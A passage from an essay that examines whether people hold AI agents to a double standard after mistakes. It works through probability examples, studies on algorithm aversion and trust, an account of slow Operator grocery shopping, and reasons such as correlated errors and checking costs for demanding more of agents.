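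Suppose a user has 100 mathematics questions: 40 on arithmetic, 30 on basic calculus and 30 on advanced calculus. A weak model can do only the arithmetic. The user notices, gives it only those 40 questions and gets 40 correct answers. A stronger model can do the arithmetic and the advanced calculus but not the basic calculus. After seeing it solve an advanced problem, the user gives it all 100 questions and gets 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. If each wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the user was better off with the weak model.

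Vafa and colleagues found that larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes had minor consequences, but could do worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about them. The models studied are now old, and participants saw only one answer before judging, so regular users of current agents may well judge more accurately.

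Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems humans do, so they underestimate it when it fails at easy problems and overestimate it when it solves hard ones. This helps explain why some people call an agent hopeless for misreading a shopping list while others call it a genius for proving a theorem.

### The same mistake can mean different things

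Judging an agent and a person differently after the same mistake is not always a double standard. Suppose that people who can read shopping lists get a given list wrong 2 percent of the time, and that people who can't read them do so 80 percent of the time. If you are 99.9 percent sure that your neighbor can read a list, and your neighbor then buys 15 bananas instead of five, you should still be about 96 percent sure that they can.

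Now suppose you know nothing about an agent and put the chance that it can read lists at 50 percent. After the same mistake, the same calculation lowers that chance to about 2 percent. You have applied the same rule to both, but you knew much more about your neighbor to begin with.

The critic also has to count the agent's successes. If the agent had read three other lists correctly before the mistake, the figure would be about 75 percent instead of 2 percent. This assumes that its errors on different lists are unrelated, which may not be true. Ignoring the three correct readings because an agent made them would be a double standard, and so would discounting them as luck without doing the same for a person.

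### Willingness to rely on AI

Someone can think an AI is capable and still not want to use it. The best-known experiments on relying on AI seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants could bet money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, which is strong evidence for a double standard.

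*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then change their answer. This preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did.

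The results are compatible if people readily trust algorithms at first but are slow to forgive their mistakes. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that both human and AI advice made people's answers more accurate on average, and attributed the difference in how people used the two largely to their prior beliefs.

Distrust can also be a mistake. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, participants who thought the AI was better than they were tended to improve with its help, while those who rated themselves higher tended to get worse. This is weak evidence, because only 11 participants in that comparison got worse, and five of them rated the AI about the same as themselves. Only 29 percent of users said they would use the assistant if it were available.

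More recent evidence suggests that people can be too keen on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a set of three preregistered studies, used 12 types of everyday task, each with easy and difficult versions. People overestimated the benefits of using AI on easy tasks, such as writing a short thank-you note to a birthday guest.

None of these experiments showed people a current agent working through a website. Researchers could show two groups the same record of a grocery order with three items missing, and tell one group that a human assistant placed it and the other that an agent did. They would then ask participants whether the shopper could fill another list correctly, and whether they would give the same shopper next week's order. With 200 people in each group, the test would probably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points on either question. If the groups differed only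 on the second question, that would suggest that people are cautious about using agents, not that they underrate them.

### Half an hour for the groceries

Lee's grocery order shows how easily the two questions get mixed up. The order took him under four minutes, while Operator took more than 30, with several interventions. Lee was comparing Operator with himself, and because he was a practised shopper, that was a high standard.

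A less practised shopper would probably not have changed the result, because a person would have to spend nearly two minutes on each item to be as slow as Operator. A person also would not need someone else to log in again halfway through. Lee's 16-item list was longer than the handwritten five-item list in OpenAI's launch video, but it was still a reasonable amount of shopping.

Lee wrote that he "can't imagine any normal consumer using Operator for grocery shopping", and that seems fair for the Operator of June 2025. The half-hour wait might not have mattered if the agent had filled the cart correctly while he did something else. But he had to stay nearby to intervene, which made it useless.

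He also predicted that such agents would not become popular even after developers fixed their faults, because using a website through them would be confusing and clumsy. A perfect success rate would not refute this prediction, because it is about whether people will want the product.

The order is harder to interpret as evidence of the model's ability. Lee said Operator got "more and more confused" after it lost its login. That is a natural description from a shopper, but we can't tell from it what went wrong. The model may have misunderstood the page, or the page may have shown different delivery options after the new login. To find out, someone would have to repeat the order without the logout.

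### Reasons to expect more of an agent at work

Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of AI systems than of people, but he does not discuss them. At least four deserve serious consideration.

Many copies of an agent can make the same error. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 2 percent chance of misreading their shopping list. About 20 orders will be wrong, and the number will nearly always fall between 11 and 29. An agent might have the same 2 percent error rate because it reads 49 list formats perfectly and always misreads the fiftieth. If a popular recipe site adopts that fiftieth format, 1,000 households could receive the wrong order in the same week.

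Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two independent checkers each miss 2 percent of errors, together they will miss only 0.04 percent. Two copies that miss the same errors will still miss 2 percent. Real agents vary from run to run, so their errors don't overlap completely, but the best agent in *Mind2Web 2* tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

On the other hand, a developer can correct every copy of an agent at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 human shoppers. Shared errors also mainly concern supermarkets, banks and regulators. A household that places one order a week has little reason to care whether other people's orders went wrong too.

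Agents' failures are also harder to anticipate because they don't follow the human sense of what is difficult, so a user can't easily guess where to look for them. If you know that an assistant handles everything well except returns, you can do the returns yourself, but if you don't know which tenth of the work is wrong, you have to check all of it. This reason should weaken as users learn an agent's patterns of failure, at least until the developer replaces the model.

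Agents are also less accountable. A human assistant who invents figures on an expense claim may lose their job, and fear of that probably prevents some invention. An agent has no wages or reputation to lose. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people's explanations of their own choices deserve less trust than they get, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by critics, that a person can explain what happened. A better argument is that somebody has to put the damage right. If a company accepted full liability for its agent's mistakes, much of the concern about accountability would disappear, whether or not the agent could explain itself.

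Checking an agent's work can also take more time than the agent saves. Suppose a task takes you *d* minutes, giving instructions and checking the result takes *c* minutes, and you do the task yourself whenever the agent fails. Delegating takes *c* + (1 − *s*)*d* minutes on average, where *s* is the agent's success rate. This saves time only if *s* is greater than *c*/*d*.

If a grocery order takes you four minutes, and instructing and checking an agent takes three, the agent has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to save you time on average. Even a perfect agent would save only a minute. For a one-hour task with the same three minutes of instructions and checking, a success rate just above 5 percent would be enough, although long tasks usually take longer to check. The calculation also assumes that you catch every failure. The agent needs to be far more reliable if an unnoticed mistake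 could send money to the wrong account.

The same formula works for a human assistant, since the employer wants work worth more than it costs from both. Demanding a higher success rate from an agent is therefore not necessarily a double standard, because its mistakes may be harder to find or more expensive to fix. In other jobs, an agent may need a lower success rate because it is so cheap. An employer can consistently reject an agent after counting all this, but it is a double standard to count the time spent checking an agent's work and ignore the time spent checking a new employee's.

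### Ability is a separate question

Most of these reasons do not affect what an agent is able to do. A model's ability to read a shopping list does not depend on how many copies are running, who pays if it buys the wrong bananas, or how long the cart takes to check. Similarly, a surgeon without insurance should not operate but is still able to. The risks of using an agent therefore do not show that it lacks intelligence.

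Unpredictable failures are a partial exception. If an agent reads a list correctly in one typeface and fails in another, its earlier success may have depended on something superficial, as the skin-cancer program's did. That failure is evidence about ability as well as a reason for caution. But people also make mistakes with bad handwriting and confusing layouts, so researchers should change the lists in the same ways for agents and people and measure how much worse each does.

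The rule also applies to an agent's defenders. If an agent only slipped, it should usually get the same list right on another attempt, as a careful person would. If it leaves out the onions every time, despite good conditions and clear instructions, its defenders should judge it as they would judge a person who did the same.
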